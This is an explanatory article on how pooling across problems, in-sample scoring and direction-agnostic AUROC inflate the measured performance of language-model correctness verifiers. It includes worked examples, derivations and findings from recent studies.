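# How evaluation choices inflate the measured performance of correctness verifiers: pooling across problems, in-sample scoring and direction-agnostic AUROC

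## What a correctness verifier is and how its scores are judged

A correctness verifier is any procedure that scores a language model's answer, with a higher score meant to indicate that the answer is more likely to be right. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with some randomness, so the same model can solve a mathematics problem on one run and fail on the next. People who use these models seldom have an answer key, so they use verifiers to choose among several answers or to decide which answers need a human check or a stronger model.

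Researchers usually report a verifier's quality as a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Chi (2026), in *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation*, notes that published values for one family of low-compute verifiers range from 0.55 to above 0.80, with no agreement about the cause. The spread could come partly from real differences between verifiers and partly from how each study computed AUROC.

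### Kinds of verifier

An early example is *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), whose researchers sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a model to output the probability that a solution is correct. Five kinds of verifier now recur in the literature:

- Token statistics summarise the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens while it wrote the answer; the best known is entropy, which is low when one token takes nearly all the probability.
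- A stated probability, often under the name P(True), comes from asking a model whether its own answer is true and reading off the probability of "true" or "yes".
- A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict correctness from a model's hidden states, the internal activations it computes while processing text.
- Reward models are networks trained to score solutions, either as a whole (outcome reward models) or step by step with the step scores then combined (process reward models), as *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes them.
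- A judge, in the usage of *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) and much other work, is a large model with a prompt that tells it to score or compare answers.

Types of verifier can overlap. For example, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, derived two verifiers from a single judging prompt. One was the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The other was a probe on the activations at the position where the verdict would appear.

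Token statistics can be turned into a score in several ways. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines several statistics from the K most probable next tokens, with probabilities p₀ ≥ p₁ ≥ … . Maximum log probability is log p₀. Negative entropy is the sum of pⱼ log pⱼ over the K tokens. Self-certainty is the average of −log pⱼ over the same tokens, so it rises as the tokens below the top one become less likely. Each formula gives a score per token, and the answer's score is the average over the whole answer or a chosen part of it.

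### The data behind an evaluation

An evaluation starts with M problems and K attempts at each. An attempt is one answer sampled from the model, together with its reasoning. Every attempt has a score from the verifier and a label, correct or incorrect, from a source that the verifier does not see. In mathematics, the label usually comes from comparing the final answer with a reference. In programming, it comes from a test suite. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) sampled ten programs per problem and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. Both kinds of label only approximate correctness, because a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step counts as correct, and so does a program with a bug that no test exercises.

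The number of attempts per problem varies widely between studies. Chi used 64 attempts at each of 400 mathematics problems. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) used one public collection of 192,315 attempts at 91,573 problems, about two per problem, and another with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. Some studies sample only one attempt per problem.

A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at it that are correct. Many problems have a pass rate of 0 or 1. Problems with both correct and incorrect attempts are called mixed, and they can be a minority. For one of the models in Chi, only 179 of the 400 problems had at least two correct and two incorrect attempts out of 64.

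### AUROC as a share of pairs

Take every correct attempt and set it against every incorrect one. AUROC is the share of these correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct attempt has the higher score, with a tie counting one half. In the notation of *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026), where p⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen correct attempt and p⁻ that of a randomly chosen incorrect one,

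AUROC = Pr[p⁺ > p⁻] + ½ Pr[p⁺ = p⁻].

Suppose a verifier has scored six attempts, three at problem A and three at problem B (the numbers are invented):

| Attempt | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | correct |
| A2 | 0.7 | correct |
| A3 | 0.8 | incorrect |
| B1 | 0.4 | correct |
| B2 | 0.4 | incorrect |
| B3 | 0.2 | incorrect |

Three correct and three incorrect attempts make nine pairs. A1 outscores all three incorrect attempts, for 3 points. A2 outscores B2 and B3 but scores below A3, for 2 points. B1 scores below A3, ties with B2 and outscores B3, for 1.5 points. The total is 6.5 out of 9, so AUROC is 0.72.

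The name AUROC refers to the area under a curve, which equals the same number. To draw the curve, we go down the list from the highest score to the lowest, moving up by a third for each correct attempt and right by a third for each incorrect one. The area under each rightward step is proportional to the number of correct attempts already passed, which are the ones that outscore that incorrect attempt. A tie between a correct and an incorrect attempt produces a diagonal segment, and the triangle under it adds the half point.

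AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all six scores, or dividing them by ten, would leave the AUROC at 0.72. A verifier can therefore have a high AUROC while its scores are useless as probabilities, so researchers who need accurate probabilities measure calibration separately. *REWIND* (2026) reports a study of 20 responses per problem on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Average token entropy was 0.371 for incorrect responses and 0.177 for correct ones. Entropy should be higher when an answer is wrong, so the study counted pairs in which the incorrect response had the higher value. The AUROC was 0.746, which means that in roughly one pair in four the correct response had the higher entropy.

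### Metrics that need a threshold

Accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy require a cut-off to turn each score into a decision to accept or reject the attempt. Accuracy is the share of all attempts that the verifier classifies correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted attempts that are correct) and recall (the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of incorrect attempts that the verifier rejects.

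On the six attempts above, the same scores give different results as the cut-off moves:

| Accept if score is at least | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy agree here only because half of the attempts are correct. They differ when most attempts share a label. In one of the test sets that Campos and colleagues built from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming challenges, 80.4% of the programs by the model gpt-oss-20b passed their tests. A rule that accepts every program would have an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 0.89, but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The model's own yes/no verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 62.8% and accepted 44.6% of the programs, which together imply an accuracy of about 55%. The verdicts are therefore much less accurate than accepting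 everything, but their balanced accuracy is better than chance. Balanced accuracy is the fairer measure, because accepting everything does not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) uses a "balanced F1" for similar reasons, to score verifiers that must accept or reject a whole proof. It is the harmonic mean of the two rates that balanced accuracy averages.

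For a verifier that outputs only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. Let a be the share of correct attempts it accepts and b the share of incorrect attempts it rejects. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect attempt, the correct one scores higher with probability ab. The two tie, both accepted or both rejected, with probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so it equals (a + b)/2, which is balanced accuracy. Gulati and Wunder prefer the continuous probability of YES because a yes-or-no verdict produces so many ties that most of the ranking information is lost.

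### Two jobs for a verifier

One use of a verifier is to choose among attempts at the same problem. In best-of-n selection, the model makes n attempts and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. The natural measure is the share of problems on which the returned attempt is correct. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports this share for n = 32, using only mixed problems, which have both correct and incorrect attempts, because on other problems the choice can't affect the result. On the 3,483 mixed problems from Countdown, a number puzzle, its verifier reduced the error rate from 24.7% with majority voting to 3.1%.

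For this job, only comparisons between attempts at the same problem matter. Adding 10 to every score on problem B would not change which attempt is selected. Chi gives an example where selection fails. A model was asked how often a prime number should come up in 720 rolls of a die. One correct solution (360) had an entropy of 0.012 at its final token, while two wrong ones had entropies of 0.008 (1080) and 0.341 (480). Selecting the solution with the lowest entropy therefore gives the wrong answer, 1080.

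Selection results also depend on the rule that turns scores into a choice, so they cannot replace a measure of ranking. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with weighted voting, in which each attempt's score counts as votes for its answer. Suppose four of five attempts share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the one correct attempt scores 2. The verifier ranks the correct attempt above all the wrong ones, but the wrong answer wins the vote 4 to 2.

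A verifier's other job is to decide which problems' answers to trust, which to check and which to send to a stronger model. Here there is typically one answer per problem, and the comparison runs between different problems. Gulati and Wunder study the case of a fixed budget, where a reviewer can look at only a small fraction of the answers and should get those most likely to be wrong. They show that AUROC is tied to the share of errors that such a review would catch, averaged over every possible budget from none to all:

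average share of errors caught = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC,

where π is the share of answers that are wrong. On the six attempts above, taken as six answers awaiting review, this comes to 0.61, against 0.5 for reviewing in random order. The average gives an 80% budget as much weight as a 5% budget, which few reviewers could afford to do. With the model Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Gulati and Wunder could not establish a difference in AUROC between their probe and the judge's probability of YES, yet at a 5% budget the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

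When a problem is sent for more computation, the extra attempts may also be wrong, or may replace a right answer with a wrong one. The ideal score for choosing these problems would therefore predict whether more computation will improve the outcome, not whether the current answer is right. More computation can also raise accuracy on randomly chosen problems, so Gulati and Wunder credit a score only with what it adds over random choice with the same amount of computation.

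A score that reflects only how hard a problem is can flag problems that need checking, but it is useless for choosing among attempts at the same problem. Campos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the predictors they tested on code, which were better at finding problems that needed checking than at picking the right program for a given problem. An AUROC therefore means little unless the reader knows which pairs went into it. In the worked example, four of the nine pairs compare attempts at the same problem, and five compare attempts at different problems.

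Three choices in computing the performance figure can make a weak verifier look strong. Researchers may pool attempts from different problems, so that separating easy problems from hard ones raises the figure. They may fit or choose some part of the verifier, such as its threshold, on the same data they use to compute the figure. They may also report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which counts a score as successful even if it tends to rank incorrect attempts above correct ones.

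## Pooling: how problem difficulty enters the score

Pooled AUROC compares every correct attempt with every incorrect one, including attempts at different problems. Most correct attempts come from easy problems and most incorrect ones from hard problems, so when a pair spans two problems, the correct attempt tends to come from the easier one. A score that separates easy problems from hard ones will rank most of these pairs correctly, even if it cannot tell a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same problem.

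### Splitting the pairs

Let λ be the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both attempts come from one problem. Same-problem AUROC is the share of those pairs that the verifier ranks correctly. Cross-problem AUROC is the share it ranks correctly among all other pairs. Pooled AUROC is an average over all the pairs, so

pooled AUROC = λ × same-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × cross-problem AUROC.

Bulut gives this identity, as do Zhou and colleagues. In the earlier example of six attempts at problems A and B, four of the nine pairs compare attempts at the same problem, and the verifier scores 2.5 points on them, for an AUROC of 0.625. It scores 4 points on the five pairs that span the two problems, for an AUROC of 0.80. The weighted average is 4/9 × 0.625 + 5/9 × 0.80 = 0.72, which is the pooled AUROC.

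The size of λ depends on the number of problems and on how widely their pass rates vary. The formula for it below is an original derivation. Suppose there are M problems with K attempts each, and problem i has pass rate pᵢ. That problem has Kpᵢ correct and K(1 − pᵢ) incorrect attempts, which make K²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) pairs. If μ is the mean pass rate, the whole data set has KMμ correct and KM(1 − μ) incorrect attempts, which make K²M²μ(1 − μ) pairs. Adding up the same-problem pairs and dividing by the total gives

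λ = E[p(1 − p)] / (Mμ(1 − μ)),

where E means the average over problems.

The numerator equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of the pass rates, so λ is at most 1/M, a value it reaches only when all problems are equally hard. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6 and μ(1 − μ) is 1/4, so λ is about 0.67% for 100 problems. Sampling more attempts does little to raise λ, because K cancels. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks: two years of the AIME mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across the 15 model–benchmark combinations, an average of 99.05% of correct–incorrect pairs spanned two questions.

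With one attempt per problem, every observed pass rate is 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is always 0. λ is therefore 0, and every pair combines attempts at two different problems. Bulut points out that a pooled AUROC from such data, however high, cannot by itself show that the verifier has any information about the individual attempt.

A pooled AUROC can reflect information about the attempt even when λ is small, because that information also helps rank pairs that span two problems, provided the scores are on a common scale. If the score distribution for correct attempts is the same in every problem, and likewise for incorrect attempts, then cross-problem AUROC equals same-problem AUROC and pooling changes nothing. A pooled AUROC of 0.80 could come from a verifier like this or from a score that only tracks which problems are easy.

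### What difficulty alone can earn

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question and one response to the second are correct. The verifier scores every response to the first question 1 and every response to the second 0.

The ten correct and ten incorrect responses form 100 pairs. In 18 of these, nine per question, both responses answer the same question and their scores tie, which adds half a point per pair, or 9 points. In another 81 pairs, a correct response to the first question is paired with an incorrect response to the second and has the higher score, which adds 81 points. In the remaining pair, the correct response to the second question has a lower score than the incorrect response to the first, which adds none. The total is 90 points out of 100, so pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though AUROC within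 each question is 0.5.

The score in this example is a question-only predictor, which gives every attempt at a problem the same score. The derivation below, also original, gives the highest pooled AUROC such a predictor can reach, assuming it ranks problems perfectly by pass rate.

Draw two problems at random, allowing the same problem to come up twice, and take one attempt at each. Call their pass rates p and p′, and suppose that p is the higher. The attempt at the easier problem is correct and the other incorrect with probability p(1 − p′), and in that case the predictor ranks the pair correctly. The opposite happens with probability p′(1 − p), and the predictor ranks the pair wrongly. The difference between the two probabilities is

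p(1 − p′) − p′(1 − p) = p − p′.

Over all draws, the probability of a correct ranking therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by E|p − p′|, the average gap between two pass rates. The probability of drawing one correct and one incorrect attempt at all is 2μ(1 − μ). AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the share of pairs in the right order and the share in the wrong order, which gives

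difficulty-only AUROC = 1/2 + E|p − p′| / (4μ(1 − μ)).

In Zhou and colleagues' example, the two draws come from different questions half of the time, and the pass rates then differ by 0.8, so E|p − p′| is 0.4. The mean pass rate is 0.5, which makes the denominator 1, so the formula gives a difficulty-only AUROC of 0.90. For pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, E|p − p′| is 1/3 and the difficulty-only AUROC is 0.83.

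Bulut states that ranking problems by pass rate is optimal among question-only predictors. The derivation shows that swapping two problems in this ranking always loses more pairs than it gains, because p − p′ is positive whenever p is the higher rate. The formula therefore gives the highest AUROC a question-only predictor can reach, and this ceiling depends heavily on the mix of problems. The values below follow from the two formulas.

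| Pass rates of the problems | λ with 100 problems | Difficulty-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1.00% | 0.50 |
| Spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.94% | 0.64 |
| Half 0.2, half 0.8 | 0.64% | 0.80 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.67% | 0.83 |
| One third each at 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.33% | 0.94 |
| All 0 or 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Problems that the model always or never solves raise the ceiling most. A researcher could therefore increase a verifier's pooled AUROC, without changing the verifier, by adding very easy and very hard problems to the benchmark.

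The formula requires the true pass rates. Rates estimated from a few attempts vary more than the true ones because of sampling noise, and they also include each attempt's own label, which is a form of in-sample scoring. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rates observed with two attempts per problem would give 0.94 instead of 0.83. With 64 attempts, they would give 0.84.

Researchers can calculate a similar ceiling whenever a score might depend on only part of the input. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers meant to check a statement against both a patient's report and a cited reference text. They computed the highest AUROC possible without the report by giving the same score to all examples with the same statement and citation. On their main test set, a word-frequency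 baseline without access to the report reached an AUROC of 0.966, higher than all five language models they prompted without further training and all seven public verifiers.

The effect also occurs when scores vary within each group. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes an "AUC paradox" using two simulated sets of cases, each with an AUROC of 0.7. In one set 20% of cases were positive, and in the other 80% were positive and all the scores were much higher. The combined AUROC was 0.85. The decomposition explains this result. For two sets of equal size whose scores do not overlap, λ is 0.32, another 64% of the pairs are correctly ordered pairs across the two sets, and the total is 0.32 × 0.7 + 0.64 = 0.86.

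### When pooling lowers AUROC or reverses an order

Pooling can also make a verifier look worse than it is when scores differ in level between problems for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Suppose half of the attempts at every problem are correct and the verifier ranks them perfectly within each problem, so it would always select a correct answer. Suppose also that each problem's scores occupy a separate range. When a pair spans two problems, the correct attempt is equally likely to be in the higher or the lower range, so cross-problem AUROC is 0.5. Here λ is 1/M, and pooled AUROC is 1/2 + 1/(2M), which equals 0.75 for two problems and 0.505 for 100.

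Token statistics can shift in this way. Zhou and colleagues found that the logit gap, the difference in log probability between the most probable token and the twentieth, averaged 14.6 on word-like tokens and 23.1 on tokens that contain digits. A problem whose solutions contain many numbers could therefore get higher average scores than an equally difficult problem whose solutions are mostly prose.

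Zhou and colleagues also averaged the scores with equal weight on words, punctuation, symbols and digits. They measured what they call the cross-question C-Index, the share of question pairs in which the question with the higher pass rate also had the higher average score. For the model Qwen3-8B, equal weighting raised it from 0.767 to 0.807. Differences in the mix of tokens may well have obscured some of the difficulty signal, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the AUROC within questions also rose slightly.

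If harder problems tend to get higher scores, cross-problem AUROC can fall below 0.5. A score that ranked problems in exactly the wrong order would have a pooled AUROC of 0.17 on evenly spread pass rates, which is 1 minus the 0.83 above.

Since pooling can raise one verifier's figure and lower another's, it can change which of them comes out ahead. When a comparison holds in every group but reverses once the groups are combined, statisticians speak of Simpson's paradox. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct an example with three groups, in each of which half of the cases are positive:

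- Score A is perfect within each group, but the groups' scores lie in separate ranges.
- Score B is on a common scale and has an AUROC of 0.71 within each group and on any mixture of them.

| Data | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|
| Any single group | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two groups in equal parts | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Three groups in equal parts | 0.67 | 0.71 |

A wins on each group alone and on every mixture of two groups, yet B wins on the equal mixture of all three. They prove that such examples exist for any number of groups, so checking all the smaller mixtures can still miss a reversal. The groups in their work are tasks or types of image corruption, but the algebra is the same if each group is one problem.

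They also looked for reversals in real data, using 35 uncertainty measures on 11,019 answers by the model Stable LM 2 12B to four question-answering tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of measures, on the half of the data reserved for confirmation, one measure did better than the other within all four tasks but worse on some mixture of them. A pair counted if their search found any such mixture, so the total shows how often a reversal is possible, not how often it occurs at the benchmark's own proportions. Checks of the correctness labels also changed several of the reversals they examined. All 66 disappeared when they converted each measure's scores to a common distribution across tasks, but this conversion can discard real information about which tasks are riskier.

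In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) found that pooling the four parts of UNO-Bench in their original proportions reversed the ranking of two methods. The benchmark has questions about audio, images and combinations of the two. The first method, which asks the model MiniCPM-o 4.5 for the probability that its answer is correct, had a pooled AUROC of 0.698. The second, a score they built from the similarity between reasoning steps, answers and inputs, had a pooled AUROC of 0.650. Averaged over the four parts, the AUROCs were 0.656 and 0.660, respectively.

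The other method's lead of almost 0.05 has disappeared, but a margin of 0.004 is too small to show that Ghinassi and colleagues' own score is better. They attribute the lead to the model's stated probabilities being higher on the parts of the benchmark where it succeeds more often. This is not strictly Simpson's paradox, because the result is an average over the parts and not a win on every part.

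The changes in ranking between within-question and pooled AUROC are much smaller in Zhou and colleagues. With Gemma 4-E4B, maximum log probability has a higher AUROC than the logit gap within questions (0.667 against 0.656) but a marginally lower one after pooling (0.835 against 0.836). The four scores they compared all come from the same token probabilities, which may be why pooling affects them so similarly.

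### The precedent in medical statistics

Medical researchers face the same issue when a diagnostic test's result varies with age or sex as well as with disease. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, describe a remedy that Janes and Pepe proposed in 2009. It averages the ROC curves at each value of the covariate (age, for example), weighted by the covariate's distribution among people who have the disease. In their simulations, the pooled curve lay below the adjusted one when the covariate shifted the test results but was unrelated to the disease. When the covariate was related to the disease, the pooled curve lay above or below, depending on the direction of the relation. For a correctness verifier, the covariate is the problem being solved. Adjusting for a covariate is different from adding it to the score.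 *The effect of host factors on discriminatory performance of a transcriptomic signature*, a tuberculosis study, explains that a combined score can perform well even when the test is poor, if the covariate is a good predictor.

### Averaging over problems

An evaluation that uses only same-problem pairs still has to combine the problems into one number. Three weightings are in use, and they treat easy and hard problems very differently. The table gives each problem's weight relative to a problem with a pass rate of 0.5, assuming all problems have the same number of attempts.

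| Weighting | Pass rate 0.05 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By number of correct–incorrect pairs | 0.19 | 1 | 0.19 |
| By number of incorrect attempts | 1.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

Zhou and colleagues weight problems equally for their main results. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) weights clusters of tissue samples by their size. *LPDS* (2026), which measures how well a difficulty score predicts errors on variations of the same problem template, weights each template by its number of pairs. The λ decomposition also requires pair weighting, so "same-problem AUROC" in that identity always means the pair-weighted average. Bulut chose in advance to weight by incorrect attempts, which corresponds to the covariate-adjusted curve if we treat an incorrect attempt as a person with the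 disease.

The choice between weighting questions equally and weighting pairs equally can determine whether a verifier appears to work at all. For the logit gap with Gemma 4-26B, Zhou and colleagues report a within-problem AUROC of 0.568 when questions count equally and 0.498 when pairs do. Across all five models, the averages are 0.615 and 0.583. Weighting questions equally gives the higher figure when the score works better on questions with very high or very low pass rates than on those near 0.5.

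Bulut found a similar pattern with probes he trained separately on each of 22 problems. On the hidden states after four tokens, the signal was concentrated in three problems where failures were rare. These three contain 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they get under 4% of the weight when problems are weighted by incorrect attempts, but they would get nearly 14% if problems counted equally. His main probe, trained across problems, scored about the same under two weightings, 0.496 by incorrect attempts and 0.515 by pairs, and both confidence intervals included 0.5.

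Equal weighting gives noisy per-problem AUROCs as much weight as precise ones. A problem with 63 correct attempts and one incorrect one has 63 pairs, but they all contain the same incorrect attempt, so the problem's AUROC depends entirely on where that attempt ranks. For a verifier at chance whose scores have no ties, the standard deviation of this AUROC is 0.29, compared with 0.07 for a problem with 32 correct and 32 incorrect attempts. In general, the variance at chance is (K + 1)/(12ab), where a and b are the numbers of correct and incorrect attempts. Pair weighting weights each problem in proportion to ab, which minimizes the noise at chance when every problem has K attempts.

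Equal weighting still suits the task of selecting one answer per problem, since each problem counts once. Requiring a minimum number of correct and incorrect attempts per problem reduces the noise but excludes more problems. Pair weighting gives a steadier figure, but it mostly reflects problems of medium difficulty.

### What is lost by keeping only mixed problems

Under any weighting, a problem that is not mixed drops out because it has no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare. In Zhou and colleagues, 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question were mixed, so about a third did not contribute to within-problem AUROC. This exclusion doesn't matter for selecting among answers to the same problem, but it is a serious loss if the verifier is used to decide which answers to trust, because reliably flagging problems the model never solves does not raise within-problem AUROC.

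The set of mixed problems also depends on the number of attempts. With K attempts, a problem with true pass rate p is mixed with probability 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ. At a pass rate of 0.95, this is 19% with four attempts and 96% with 64, so sampling more attempts brings more very easy and very hard problems into the average. The set also depends on the model, since a stronger model has fewer mixed problems among the easy ones and a weaker model has fewer among the hard ones. Two models' within-problem AUROCs may therefore describe different parts of the same benchmark, unless the researchers restrict the comparison to problems that are mixed for both models.

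Dropping problems removes a smaller share of the same-problem evidence than of the problems. The 22 problems that Bulut kept, out of 128, contained 84% of the same-problem pairs, because nearly solved problems have few such pairs.

The comparison with cross-problem figures is more sensitive to which problems are included. If a third of the problems have a pass rate of 0, a third 0.5 and a third 1, a score based only on difficulty has a pooled AUROC of 0.94. On the mixed problems alone, its AUROC is 0.5 because they are all equally hard. Zhou and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect for the logit gap, whose cross-question C-Index was 0.740 on all questions and 0.666 on the mixed ones. Its lead over within-problem AUROC shrank from 0.125 to 0.051 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.112). For Gemma 4-26B the order reversed, with 0.498 across questions and 0.568 within them, although the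 interval for that difference was wide and included zero. Comparing a pooled figure from all problems with a within-problem figure from the mixed ones therefore changes both the kind of pair and the set of problems. Separating the two effects requires a pooled figure from the same mixed problems.

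## Pooling: how much of reported performance is difficulty

Differences in problem difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC, up to a ceiling that depends on how widely pass rates vary. To measure difficulty's share of a reported AUROC, researchers need either a baseline score that is the same for every attempt at a problem or enough attempts per problem to compute a within-problem AUROC. Recent studies of mathematics, science questions and code have used both methods. In most of the cases they tested, much of the pooled AUROC of low-compute verifiers came from separating easy problems from hard ones.

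### A score that ignores the attempt

Bulut scored each attempt by the pass rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This leave-one-out pass rate uses neither the wording of the problem nor anything the model wrote in the attempt. Its pooled AUROC was 0.873 (95% interval 0.870 to 0.876) on the 192,315 attempts, all by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The papers on hidden-state probes that Bulut cites report values from 0.79 to 0.95, so a score computed without the attempt falls within their range.

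For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, which makes the score either 0 or 1. The AUROC of a yes-or-no score equals its balanced accuracy, so 0.873 is roughly the average of two probabilities: that the other attempt is correct when this one is correct, and that it is incorrect when this one is incorrect. If attempts at a problem succeed independently with probability p, this average works out (in an original derivation) to

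1/2 + Var(p) / (2μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the mean pass rate. Pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 would give only 0.67. A value of 0.873 requires the variance to be about three quarters of its maximum, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 solved most of these problems either nearly every time or almost never. The true ceiling for this collection is probably higher, because a single other attempt is a noisy estimate of the pass rate.

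Bulut repeated the calculation on 64 questions from GPQA-Diamond, with 256 attempts per question by Llama-3.3-70B, and obtained 0.917 (0.875 to 0.938). These questions have four options, so a model that can't solve one will still sometimes guess correctly. Guessing narrows the range of pass rates and should lower the figure, but the figure was higher than in mathematics.

Both results show how far difficulty can go on real data. They do not show that any particular probe relies on it.

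### A probe on the first four tokens

Joey David's *Temporal predictors of outcome in reasoning language models* (2025) reported an AUROC of 0.84 for an early-token probe. It used one attempt per problem, so we can't tell from the AUROC alone how much of the probe's performance comes from problem difficulty and how much from information about the attempt.

Bulut reconstructed the probe on the public collection of 256 attempts that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made at each of 128 mathematics problems. He ran the saved text through a compressed copy of the model to recover its hidden states, then trained a logistic regression on the states at the first four tokens. He kept all attempts at a problem on the same side of each training–test split. On eight attempts per problem, the pooled AUROC was 0.849 (0.735 to 0.919), close to the published value.

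He then evaluated the same probe on all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527). He repeated this at ten points between 4 and 512 tokens and could not distinguish any of the within-problem results from chance.

The pooled AUROC also fell as the model wrote more, from 0.678 after eight tokens to 0.586 after 16 and around 0.55 from 32 tokens onwards. Bulut attributes this to the hidden states losing information about the prompt as generation proceeds. Even at its best, the probe captured only part of the difficulty signal, since the pass rate of the other 255 attempts had an AUROC of 0.981 on the same pooled set.

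A within-problem average near chance can hide a signal in a few problems, so Bulut ran two more checks after seeing the main results. In the first, he subtracted each problem's mean hidden state before training so the probe could not use differences between problems. The probe was still at chance after four tokens, but it reached 0.556 (0.522 to 0.588) after 32 and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 at later points.

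The second check used the separate per-problem probes. In the three low-failure problems that held the early signal, their AUROCs after four tokens were 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. In the first two problems, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, because the model had answered with little reasoning. The third had no such difference in length. When Bulut shuffled the labels and retrained, the best of the 22 probes scored between 0.53 and 0.76, so 0.78 is only slightly above what chance can produce across 22 problems. The other two values are much harder to attribute to chance.

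Some failures are therefore visible from the first tokens, but they are too few to explain the pooled result. The intervals also limit the size of the average effect. Under Bulut's chosen weighting, the upper limit at four tokens was 0.527, though individual problems could exceed it.

Bulut also tested early signals on new attempts by two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. He had one main run per model and problem, so he compared against a question-only baseline: the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, five simple statistics of the problem text and the model's identity. Adding 15 statistics from the first 512 tokens raised AUROC on held-out problems from 0.828 to 0.853, with an interval for the gain of −0.054 to +0.167. With only 33 held-out runs, this test is compatible with both no effect and a substantial one, so it is much weaker evidence than the within-problem result.

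Bulut does not claim to have overturned any published figure. Some probes use hidden states from later in the reasoning, just after the model writes an intermediate answer, and one attempt can contain both right and wrong intermediate answers. He predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem evaluation would shrink these probes' results too, but has not tested this. His within-problem experiment covers only mathematics, one fairly small model and the first 512 tokens.

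### Token statistics from the whole answer

Zhou and colleagues scored complete responses, so their scores cover the later tokens that Bulut left out. For each of the 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, they computed AUROC separately for pairs of responses to the same question and pairs of responses to different questions. The table shows the averages over the 15 combinations, with every pair in a group weighted equally.

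| Score | Same question | Different questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Self-certainty | 0.584 | 0.799 | 0.797 |
| Negative entropy | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.707 |
| Maximum log probability | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

The pooled column is almost identical to the column for different questions, because on average 99.05% of the correct–incorrect pairs contain responses to two different questions. Negative entropy and maximum log probability are close to useless for selecting among responses to one question, even though all four scores appear to have some use as verifiers in the pooled column.

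The scores did better on pairs from different questions than on pairs from the same question in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and score, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 47. For the logit gap, the difference was about 0.25 on the two AIME competitions and 0.15 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS-20B had the weakest logit-gap result after pooling (0.684) and one of the weakest within questions (0.526), while Qwen3-32B had 0.846 after pooling and 0.642 within questions.

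Subtracting one column from another only roughly measures how much performance is due to difficulty, because information about the attempt can also help to rank pairs from different questions. A same-question AUROC of 0.583 therefore does not mean that attempt-level information contributes exactly 0.083 to the pooled figure. The table does show that these scores are far better at ranking attempts at different questions than attempts at the same question.

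The position of the tokens also matters. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logit gap over a short opening of each response, the score helped rank questions by difficulty but was near chance at separating correct from incorrect responses to the same question. The end of the response was more informative about correctness. Scoring only the final answer's tokens gave an average within-question AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.615 for the whole response.

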